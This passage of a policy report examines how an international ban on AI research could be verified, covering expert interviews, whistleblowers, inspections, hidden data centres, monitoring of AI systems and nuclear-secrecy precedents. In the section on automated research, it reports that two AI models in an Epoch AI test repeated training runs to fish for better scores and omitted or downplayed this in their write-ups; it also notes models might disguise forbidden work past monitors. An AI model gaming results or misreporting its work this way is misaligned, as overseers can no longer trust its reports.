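Scher and colleagues estimate the number of experts by adding up the listed contributors to six models: 470 for GPT-5, 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, 559 for Llama 3, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Qwen3 and 168 for Kimi K2, or 2,708 in total. Anthropic, xAI and some other companies don't publish enough detail to count, so they estimate that leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff. The people critical to frontier development probably number in the hundreds.

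Wider definitions give much larger numbers. Scher and colleagues put attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000, which may count some people more than once. They concluded that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. They based this on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data that had 8 million users in April 2025, and on Andrew Ng's machine learning course, which about 4.8 million students had taken.

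Whether regular interviews are practical depends on which group is interviewed. If one team can hold two interviews a day for 220 days a year, 12 teams could interview all 5,000 company researchers every year, and 160 teams could interview 70,000 people. Interviewing ten million people a year would require nearly 23,000 teams.

A secret programme is easier to detect when the field has few experts, because their colleagues know who they are. Barnett argues that a government might struggle to recruit top researchers without anyone noticing. Watching experts works best if the programme needs people who are already well known. The contributor lists for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 each have fewer than 200 names, and a large country could probably train that many new researchers within a few years. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Watching experts would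 also reveal less if AI systems could replace them.

Larger projects are also more likely to be exposed. If each participant had an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing the project in a given year, a project with 200 people would have an 87 per cent chance of exposure that year, and one with ten people would have about a 10 per cent chance. Baker and colleagues warn that a state could use only a small group of carefully vetted people and keep them under surveillance. If vetting and surveillance cut each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, even the 200-person project's yearly chance of exposure would fall to 18 per cent.

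### Interviews and employment records

Under Article IX of MIRI's draft agreement, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had done restricted research or who worked in related areas. The researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This would protect researchers from intimidation by foreign officials, but few people would admit to working on a secret state programme in front of that state's officials.

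Baker and colleagues suggest limiting interview questions to a narrow list agreed in advance, so that inspectors don't collect unrelated secrets. The most useful questions are probably factual ones, such as where someone works, with whom and on which computers, because inspectors can compare the answers with records and other interviews. Participants in a secret project could agree on a false story, but they might struggle to tell it convincingly.

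The inspectors would also monitor researchers' employment and, under the broader draft from If Anyone Builds It, their whereabouts. If an expert in training methods left a university and reported no new job, inspectors would have a reason to ask questions. But a ban would put many AI researchers out of work, so an employment gap would usually be innocent.

Governments could make these records more informative by helping researchers find permitted work. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers employed on peaceful projects. A similar programme for AI would give researchers less reason to accept a secret job, and unexplained gaps in their records would stand out more.

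### Why screening everyone produces mostly false alarms

Interviews are much less useful as a general test for lying. Suppose inspectors interview 50,000 researchers, 20 of whom are violators, and flag 80 per cent of the violators and 10 per cent of everyone else. They would miss four violators and flag the other 16, along with 4,998 innocent people. Only about one in 313 of those flagged would be guilty.

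If an investigator needed a week to clear each flagged person, the work would occupy about a hundred investigators for a year. A second interview with the same error rates would reduce the false alarms to about 500, but it would also miss three more violators. These figures assume that the two results are independent, but someone who seemed evasive because they were nervous might well seem evasive again.

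These error rates are better than the polygraph evidence supports. A polygraph records physical responses, such as breathing and sweating, while a person answers questions. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed 52 sets of laboratory results and found that polygraphs did better than chance with people not trained to beat them. It plotted the results against two curves with accuracy scores of 0.81 and 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the test scores of guilty and innocent people follow bell curves of equal width, a polygraph set to catch 80 per cent of violators would wrongly flag about 34 per cent of innocent people at an accuracy score of 0.81 and 15 per cent at 0.91.

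| Who takes the test | Innocent people wrongly flagged | Violators caught | False alarms | Flagged people who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 researchers, 20 of them violators | 10 per cent | 16 | 4,998 | 1 in 313 |
| The same group, on the higher polygraph curve | 15 per cent | 16 | about 7,300 | 1 in 460 |
| The same group, on the lower polygraph curve | 34 per cent | 16 | about 17,200 | 1 in 1,080 |
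| 100 suspects, 20 of them violators | 10 per cent | 16 | 8 | 2 in 3 |

Results outside the laboratory could be worse. Most of the laboratory studies asked about a specific event, such as a mock theft, and their participants risked far less than a real suspect does. In employee screening, the examiner has to ask general questions, and the National Research Council warned that even the person answering may not know what counts as a truthful reply. The question "Have you done restricted research?" would raise the same difficulty under a treaty whose definitions experts dispute.

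In a newer experiment, reported in *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, examiners correctly classified 15 of 17 people who had concealed knowledge of a crime and 15 of 17 who had none. The error rate of about 12 per cent is close to that in the worked example, but the setting was favourable. The examiners knew which crime they were asking about, and they had left out five recordings that showed signs of participants trying to disrupt the test with deep breathing or finger and hand movements.

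Scher would fund research into better lie detection, arguing that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend it because governments could abuse the technology. For screening a whole profession, the numbers support Baker and colleagues, since a weak signal would put thousands of innocent people under suspicion. Interviews make more sense once other evidence has narrowed the search. In the last row of the table, a fifth of the suspects are guilty, so the same imperfect interview is right about two out of three people it flags.

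### Would people report a secret project?

Evidence of secret projects could come from whistleblowers, whom Scher puts first among the ways of finding them. Article X would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who reported violations in good faith, along with family members at risk. Governments would have to prevent retaliation, and confidentiality agreements could not stop anyone from reporting. People could report anonymously, and member states would offer them and their families asylum and safe travel.

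*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines well-known cases from 1978 to 2020. At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and at least 87 per cent appeared to have acted partly for moral reasons. This somewhat supports MIRI's hope that people on a secret AI project would report it because they feared the result. However, between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation, and four of the 30 received death threats.

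Whistleblowing can also be slow. In the 19 cases where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end, it lasted a median of three years. In that time, 1,000 hidden H100s running at 40 per cent of capacity could perform more than 35 times the operations that the treaty allows for one training run. The sample contains only people who succeeded in exposing something, most of them in the United States, so it cannot show how often everyone kept quiet. A government would most need to know this about a rival's secret programme.

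Article X doesn't promise to pay whistleblowers. The commentary on it mentions payment as an option but warns that it might look like paying citizens to betray their own countries. Beri and Baker recommend giving whistleblowers a share of any resulting penalty, perhaps the 10 to 30 per cent that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays. Scher cites the same programme, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. This kind of reward would suit a case against a company, but a government hiding its own programme is unlikely to pay a fine, so the money would have to come from other member states.

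The draft also has conflicting rules on confidentiality. It requires the agreement's technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but also to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Read literally, the second rule would send a report about a secret Chinese project to the Chinese government. Even with the name removed, the details could identify someone on a small team. A whistleblower could instead go directly to a rival government, which Article X also protects, but their own government might treat that as spying. Asylum would help only if they could leave the country.

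Baker and colleagues suggest regular in-person meetings between inspectors and staff, so that an employer can't easily prevent employees from making contact. This could work well at a declared company, but inspectors couldn't arrange such meetings at a site they hadn't found.

### Intelligence and challenge inspections

Intelligence agencies can look for hidden projects without the suspect's cooperation. They could use informants, intercepted messages, satellite images, and financial records that show chip rentals or unusual hiring. Article X would forbid member states from interfering with one another's satellites and other remote monitoring, or deliberately hiding activities from it. The article doesn't require governments to spy, because Scher and colleagues expect them to do so anyway. Countries with weaker agencies could rely partly on the United States and China to watch each other.

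Scher expects AI research to leave less evidence for these agencies to find than past weapons programmes did, because it needs so few chips. Police could also run sting operations against private violators, for example by posing as recruiters for a forbidden project or as people with chips to rent.

Once a government suspected a particular site, it could request a challenge inspection. Article X sets these terms:

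- The Executive Council must approve the inspection by consensus.
- The host country must give access within 24 hours. Officials may watch the site in the meantime and search people and vehicles leaving it.
- Both the country that asked for the inspection and the country under inspection must approve the inspectors.
- Each party can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the council agrees by consensus to change the limit.

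A state would struggle to remove a large data centre in 24 hours, particularly with officials watching the exits. But its staff could erase files in that time, so the inspection would be better at finding chips than at proving what research people had done on them. Scher says that researchers benefit from keeping notes and records of experiments, which a search could recover unless the researchers had destroyed them.

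Twenty inspections a year would be enough to follow up good leads but far too few for a general search. In a country with 1,000 possible sites, inspectors would need fifty years to visit them all.

The consensus rule is the larger weakness, because the two initial council members, the United States and China, would worry most about each other's secret programmes. The draft makes no exception for a member under suspicion, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The rule would hinder inspections of other countries less, although a council member could still protect an ally.

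The other side could learn something from a veto. Baker and colleagues note that states could presume that a refusal to cooperate indicates a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. But a government might also refuse because the suspected site held unrelated military secrets. The accuser could respond with sanctions. As a last resort, Article XII would let it sabotage or attack the facilities if it had credible evidence of a serious violation, and the council would review the action afterwards. A council member could therefore bomb a site in another member's territory but could not inspect it without permission. Barring the suspect from voting would be safer, if the two governments would accept it.

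Scher suggests that an international judge could approve search warrants. The host country would have to consent to the judge's appointment but could not veto individual searches. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can already request a "challenge inspection" of another member, which the host cannot refuse, though none has ever done so.

### Why hidden data centres are the hardest problem

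Every method described so far works best when a project is large, careless or partly known. A secret state data centre may be none of these, which is partly why Scher considers it the most difficult case. It could run both experiments and AI models that work through research ideas and write code. For now, such a programme would also need human experts, who might expose it by talking or by disappearing from view. If models became good enough at research, the programme would need only the chips and not the experts.

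*How to Catch a GPU* supports this view with an analysis of compute limits, which depend on controlling known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. If a violation comes to need fewer chips, inspectors can still do the first two, because they know where the existing chips are and where factories make new ones. But hidden chips become much harder to find as the facilities that house them shrink.

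A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks unusually large for the building. In one test, software that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units resemble those on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and at 40 per cent of capacity it could perform 10²⁴ operations in about ten months.

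Electricity records have the same limitation. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, a number that intelligence agencies could check. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts, roughly the demand of 100 H100s, and many ordinary businesses use that much power too. These figures also hold only if nobody is trying to hide. A determined state might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce, so a state might be able to generate the power secretly.

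Sales records put a rough limit on how many chips could be hidden. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that further work could trace most of the rest and leave around a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If only 10,000 missing chips as powerful as H100s ended up at one secret site, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three days.

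The stock of hidden chips should shrink if governments track all new chips, since AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years. But Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it begins, so the stock could be largest when inspectors start looking.

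## What happens to verification when AI systems do the research?

Inspectors who rely on whistleblowers, interviews and employment records find secret research through the people doing it. If AI systems did most of the research, it would need far fewer people. Copying a model requires no recruitment and leaves no gap in anyone's employment record, and the copy would not contact an inspector out of conscience. Barnett concludes that rules aimed at human researchers would then be far less effective.

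Even partial automation would make a secret programme harder to find. At the 1 per cent yearly risk per participant assumed earlier, a 200-person project has an 87 per cent chance of exposure each year. If AI tools let 50 people do the same work, the chance falls to 39 per cent, and with five people it is about 5 per cent.

Automation would make some monitoring easier. Scher points out that monitoring AI systems intensively raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people that way. A researcher can think about a forbidden method at home, where few governments should monitor people. An AI agent (a model set up to carry out long tasks with software tools) works in text and code that a laboratory can record in full. But these advantages mostly apply to agents inside declared laboratories. When a member of the public uses a chatbot, the record includes that person's words, so inspectors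 who monitor the model also monitor the user. Inspectors also can't monitor copies of a model running on chips they haven't found. Scher expects AI systems to be considerably harder to detect than human researchers, especially models small enough to run on consumer hardware.

### How far had automation gone by December 2026?

By late 2026, AI systems were doing much of the everyday work at leading laboratories, under human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human researcher worked, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究*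 (2026). A few months earlier, the agents had run for less time in total than the researchers worked. However, running time is weak evidence of how useful the work was.

Anthropic says its Claude models increasingly help develop their successors (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand almost all their coding to AI.

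The agents are much better at some tasks than others. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's November figures show that they completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference software.

The best outside evidence on overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the test scores, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration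 to AI. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment on work that a broad research ban might cover. People had eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or an older model, Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The experiment compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps over working without AI.

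AI systems do much worse when nobody directs them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models tried to invent a new post-training method. Each had 3,000 chip-hours for experiments and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a method humans had recently invented, which neither AI had seen and which trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

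Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. In its working notes, Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's final write-up left out the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Two newer models failed to match the human method, even though they had probably seen it during training.

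Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, tested a wider range of skills. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both results.

These samples are small, and companies have since released stronger models. But the results suggest that a secret programme in late 2026 would still have needed skilled people to choose questions and catch false results, though probably fewer than a year earlier. Some of its projects would not have needed a large site. If the chips in Epoch AI's test were H100s, the largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored could have run all of one model's experiments in about eight days. Assuming 40 per cent utilisation, those experiments would together have used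 less than half of the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring of a single run begins.

### Would an unlimited supply of AI researchers be enough?

Automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. How much this would limit them depends on σ, which measures how easily research labour can replace compute. Published estimates of σ range from about zero to 2.58. The table uses the formula from the earlier example, in which a secret group keeps 1 per cent of its former compute, and adds AI labour. The results are percentages of the group's former research effort.

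| σ | Same labour as before | Ten times the labour | A hundred times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| 2.58 | 35 | 330 | 3,200 |

If σ is 0.7 or lower, a shortage of chips holds back automated researchers almost as much as human ones. At σ = 1, a hundredfold increase in labour makes up for all the lost compute, and at σ = 2.58 the group does far more research than before. The table somewhat overstates how much research the group could do, because AI researchers need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for experiments.

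METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. This is weak evidence about a secret group, since Anthropic has far more chips. Automation could therefore have anything from a minor to a decisive effect on how well a compute limit works.

### Checks on the AI systems

Four of the 28 measures in Scher's catalogue are aimed at AI systems that could do forbidden research. Two control how owners use their chips, and two are meant to keep capable models from being developed or spreading.

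**Monitoring requests.** Software could classify everything that passes through a model, including users' requests, the model's answers and its use of other programs. AI companies already do this to detect prohibited uses, and Scher thinks adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Proving to a rival state that the software had checked every request would be much harder. Users or the models themselves might also disguise forbidden work as permitted work.

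At best, this check shows that the software recognised no forbidden research on the chips it covered. It could also produce many false alarms. If monitored services handled a billion permitted requests a day and the software wrongly flagged one in 100,000, inspectors would have to examine 10,000 innocent requests every day. Other software could sort through most of them, but it would have difficulty with the same borderline cases, such as someone improving a training program for a protein model.

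**Allowing only approved models.** Chips could refuse to run any model that was not on an agreed list. Scher prefers this to a list of forbidden models because it is hard to show that an unfamiliar model can't do AI research. A chip could compute a short fingerprint of a model's weights and check it against the list. This would identify the model but not what it was being used for, so the list would have to contain only models that were bad at AI research or reliably refused to do it. Scher says current methods for removing dangerous skills, training models to refuse, and testing the results are not robust.

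Fine-tuning would cause further trouble because any change to a model's weights changes its fingerprint, and the draft treaty lets people fine-tune existing models without approval below 10²² FLOP. Inspectors would have to test each new version, ban unapproved fine-tuning or leave some versions unchecked. The closest precedent is the software that film and music companies use to block unauthorised copying, which has a poor record.

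**Limiting the training of capable models.** A treaty could keep developers from building models that are good at AI research. In Scher's example, code would make up no more than 5 per cent of a model's training data, and the finished model would have to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Checking the limit on code would depend on the same unfinished methods for proving which data a developer used.

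A low test score would also be weak evidence, because it shows what the testers got the model to do, not the most it could do. Inspectors could fine-tune the model first to bring out hidden abilities, but they still couldn't establish an upper limit. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

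**Protecting weights.** To automate forbidden research in secret, a group needs both unmonitored chips and a capable model. Better security at AI companies and rules against publishing the weights of such models could keep the group from getting one. Scher doubts that company security would withstand a well-resourced state. Good security also can't rule out that someone copied the weights before it was in place.

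The two controls on chip use require inspectors to know about almost every chip. Limits on training do too, since someone could use hidden chips to train a permitted model further. Protecting model weights can make up for some chips that inspectors don't know about, but only until a copy of the weights gets out.

If inspectors monitored 99.9 per cent of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips, 20,000 would remain unmonitored. If their owners kept them in 2,500 separate groups of eight, it would be difficult to use them together to train a leading model. But if eight chips were enough to run a model, each group could run its own copy. Working day and night, the 2,500 copies would complete 7,500 eight-hour shifts a day, while leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. An agent's shift in late 2026 was worth much less than a good researcher's, but with so many shifts available,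 a small gap in coverage matters much more for inference than for training.

### Must a late ban control inference?

Barnett argues that if governments wait until models can automate AI research, a ban will have to govern inference as well as training. Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but only a few to run it. Governments can therefore enforce a limit on training by focusing on large sites, but to enforce a limit on inference they have to monitor every cluster that could hold the model. The draft treaty's allowance of 16 H100s would be too generous, so governments would have to find and monitor machines that many universities and small companies own. Barnett thinks never training such models would be far less burdensome.

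Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that would allow continued use of existing models, but only because they assume governments will act before AI can substantially automate its own development.

Barnett argues that a state could delete every copy of a dangerous model and still be unable to prove it, which is a problem for using deletion as a seemingly simpler alternative to monitoring inference everywhere. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a single portable drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. Developers also make many copies during ordinary training, because they run the model on many chips at once and save intermediate versions. Even with tamper-proof logs of the training, someone might recover the weights by physically measuring the chips, and this would be easier for the developer than for an outsider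 because the developer has the hardware. If the developer had published the weights, thousands of people could have copies.

The argument about deletion is convincing, and it implies that a late ban would be harder to verify even if every government were honest. It is less clear that one hidden copy would defeat a ban. The copy would still need chips for experiments, and if σ is low, it could not do much with a few of them. Governments could also start by monitoring inference at large sites. This would miss small projects but keep them from using most of the world's compute, so even incomplete control of inference would be useful.

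A more immediate problem is that Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes any model that can substantially help to develop a directly harmful one. If METR is right about Anthropic, some existing models may already be close to meeting that definition, and the draft treaty's permission to keep using them would need to be reconsidered. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement enters into force. If so, even an early ban would need some control of inference.

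Governments may also struggle to tell when they have waited too long. Anthropic's early warning threshold is AI-driven progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to its research. In November, the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the review. Google DeepMind lists its own thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached by Gemini 4 Argon, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch. The companies define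 their thresholds differently, so all of these statements could be true, but a treaty triggered by a warning sign would have to use a single definition.

A treaty body would also need evidence that developers have reason to withhold. METR spent eleven weeks on its assessment with Anthropic's cooperation, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, which is one of the first things an inspector enforcing a research ban would ask about. A government could demand more than METR received, but inspectors from a rival state would be asking for the same information Anthropic was trying to keep from competitors.

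Delay could help verification by allowing time to build tools that don't exist yet, such as chip security features that could resist a capable state. But engineers can develop these features without anyone training a more capable model, so governments could fund that work now whether or not they want a ban.

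## What did secrecy laws achieve for nuclear weapons and cryptography?

No state has tried to enforce a ban on AI research, so the best evidence about controlling ideas comes from other fields. The United States has restricted information about nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and in 1954 it began regulating the export of encryption as though it were a weapon. These controls were meant to keep knowledge from rivals while American scientists went on using it. A research ban would be harder to achieve because it would have to stop everyone from looking for the knowledge, including the governments enforcing the ban.

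### Physicists who stopped publishing

In early 1939, physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons to split other nuclei, the result would be a chain reaction, and possibly a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wanted laboratories outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. They would still send papers to journals to record who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately.

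*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how the plan came close to working. Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University delayed its papers, although Fermi had at first dismissed the idea. A second American team promised to cooperate, the editor of the main American physics journal joined in, and two leading British physicists offered their support. But Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. Joliot disliked secrecy in principle, and the team doubted that everyone would keep to such an unusual pact. If rivals published first, the team might also lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. A mistaken press report had also persuaded its members that an American group had already announced the main result.

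In April, Joliot's team defeated the plan on its own by publishing an estimate of how many neutrons each split released. The estimate was too high, but it convinced physicists in Britain and Germany to warn their governments, and both countries began official research.

The war made physicists more willing to keep quiet. In 1940, Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing them down in a reactor. German scientists measured carbon wrongly, gave up on it and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, but it is hard to know how much the figure mattered. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, gives other possible reasons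 for the German failure, including divisions among the scientists and a lack of eagerness in their leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg.

In June 1940, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step in making plutonium from uranium, apparently without seeing its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist in Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee reviewed the papers by post, released the harmless ones and held back the rest. Breit expected to publish these eventually, with their original dates, so that the authors would get credit. Szilard had also suggested paying young physicists for the publications they gave up.

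Within weeks, Breit's committee had stopped the publication of sensitive American papers on fission, without a law or government help. Its work closely resembled the prepublication review in Scher's catalogue. But Breit had only a few editors to persuade, and he was doing so as France fell to the German army. AI researchers today can post papers online without an editor, and many don't think their work is dangerous.

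### What the silence revealed

The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics and concluded that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942, he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to start its own. Soviet spies had also obtained a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible, and Stalin approved a small research project that September. The physicist Rudolf Peierls wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1995 that it was unclear whether Flerov's letter would have made a difference by itself.

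Peierls had unintentionally helped Soviet physicists too. According to Holloway, two of them used a paper Peierls had published to calculate that a bomb would need only about ten kilograms of the right kind of uranium. Breit's committee could not have recalled that paper.

If a universal ban on AI research required every laboratory to stop publishing, inspectors could not use a lack of papers to tell a secret programme from a laboratory that had closed. They might still notice when someone who published on permitted subjects suddenly stopped.

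The United States failed to keep the design of its first bombs secret. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, followed that design. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the spies, though more slowly.

The Soviets' larger problem was uranium. When Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945, the government did not know where it would find enough ore. By 1951, the programme employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining uranium or looking for it. A hundred tons of uranium oxide that Soviet scientists found in a German town saved about a year on their first reactor.

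Spies gave the Soviet Union little help with the hydrogen bomb. Fuchs passed on early American ideas that were misleading, and Peierls reports that Holloway found no evidence of later leaks. The Soviet Union nevertheless tested a bomb similar to the American design in November 1955, three years after the first American test of such a bomb. It had taken four years to match the American fission bomb, whose design it had stolen. The comparison is rough, because by the 1950s the Soviet Union already had mines, reactors and experienced staff. But it suggests that the lack of those things had held the country back at least as much as the lack of a design.

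### Information that is born secret

After the war, Congress made nuclear secrecy permanent through the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The Act was meant to encourage "maximum scientific progress" in private research while controlling technical information. It created a category called Restricted Data, which included "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on making fissionable material and using it to produce power. All such data was restricted unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided it was safe to publish.

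Government information usually becomes secret when an official classifies it. According to a Physics World review of Alex Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data* (2021), the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 could be read more broadly, so that information about nuclear weapons is "born secret" whoever creates it. Under that reading, a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home could be holding a government secret. According to D'Agostino (2021), this special category existed because the bomb seemed to pose a unique threat to humanity. MIRI makes a similar argument about superintelligence.

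Congress replaced the Act in 1954, partly to let private companies see some of the data and build nuclear power stations. The *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* also link secrecy to inspection. With some exceptions, the United States would not share Restricted Data with other countries until there were "effective and enforceable international safeguards" against destructive uses.

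Somebody has to recognise a secret before anyone can protect it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) set out how officials did this for nuclear information, though the government has since revised the steps. An official first checked whether the information was already classified. If it wasn't, the official asked whether it concerned nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) or the use of that material for energy. The official then applied a list of criteria and, where appropriate, updated the guides that other officials used. People with authorised access had to protect the information as secret while they waited for a decision.

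The rule for classifying private work was stricter. Under the section *Privately generated restricted data* (2013), only the secretary of energy or the deputy secretary could classify information that someone had produced without a government contract. They had to decide personally and in writing, and the department had to publish a notice that didn't reveal the secret. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) reports that the government had last used this power in 2001, on an Australian company's laser method for enriching uranium.

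A senior official can personally review a case that comes up once in twenty years, but AI research would produce far more cases. In the earlier example of a screen for machine-learning papers, reviewers had to examine about 137 flagged papers a month. MIRI's treaty would give this work to a whole division, but the division would have to make similar judgements much faster and in a field where fewer results are obviously dangerous.

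### The hydrogen bomb article

The main court test of the born secret rule came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb for an article in *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. He had no security clearance and no access to Restricted Data, according to Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*. The government still argued that his article contained Restricted Data and asked a court to stop the magazine from publishing it.

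In March, a federal judge in Wisconsin granted an injunction against publishing the article. The judge doubted that it would enable anyone to build a hydrogen bomb, but thought that wrongly allowing publication could do far more harm than wrongly delaying it. Supporters of a ban on AI research often reason the same way.

The injunction lasted about six months. In September, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter by another amateur researcher that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in its November issue. As Scher and colleagues note, the Supreme Court therefore never had a chance to decide whether the born secret rule violates the right to free speech.

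By suing, officials also signalled that Morland had got something important right. Physics Today raises the possibility that the government leaked the secret itself by trying to suppress his drawings. An AI regulator would face the same problem. If it announced that it had stopped a paper on a particular kind of optimiser, other researchers would learn which kind was worth trying, but without an announcement they would not know what the law prohibited.

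### Could outsiders design a bomb?

In 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California set out to learn whether a country could design a nuclear weapon without access to secrets. It asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to try to design one using only public sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment because officials wondered which country would be next to build a bomb.

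According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, the physicists could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody gave away an answer by looking surprised. They could use the laboratory's computers for calculations. They also needed security clearances, because the law would treat any weapon they designed as secret from the moment they created it.

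The simplest option was a gun-type bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima, which fires one piece of uranium into another. The team instead chose an implosion bomb, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction begins, because they thought it had more potential and was a more interesting problem. They finished the design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and submitted it to a hypothetical test in April 1967. The weapon would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aircraft or a truck.

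It is less clear how well the design would have worked. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, a senior weapons designer at Livermore, told the team that the explosion would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". An internal State Department announcement also called the design workable. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, is more doubtful. In its own critique, Livermore reported that its detailed calculations disagreed with the team's, and that the team had little firm information about when the plutonium would sustain a chain reaction. Officials have blacked out most of the critique. Wellerstein guesses that the bomb would have produced no more than a few kilotons, compared with roughly 15 at Hiroshima.

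The experiment is good evidence that secrecy did not hide the basic design from able physicists. It is weaker evidence that they could have built a reliable weapon. Frank did not think just any three physicists would have done as well, and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Unlike the Los Alamos scientists, they also knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

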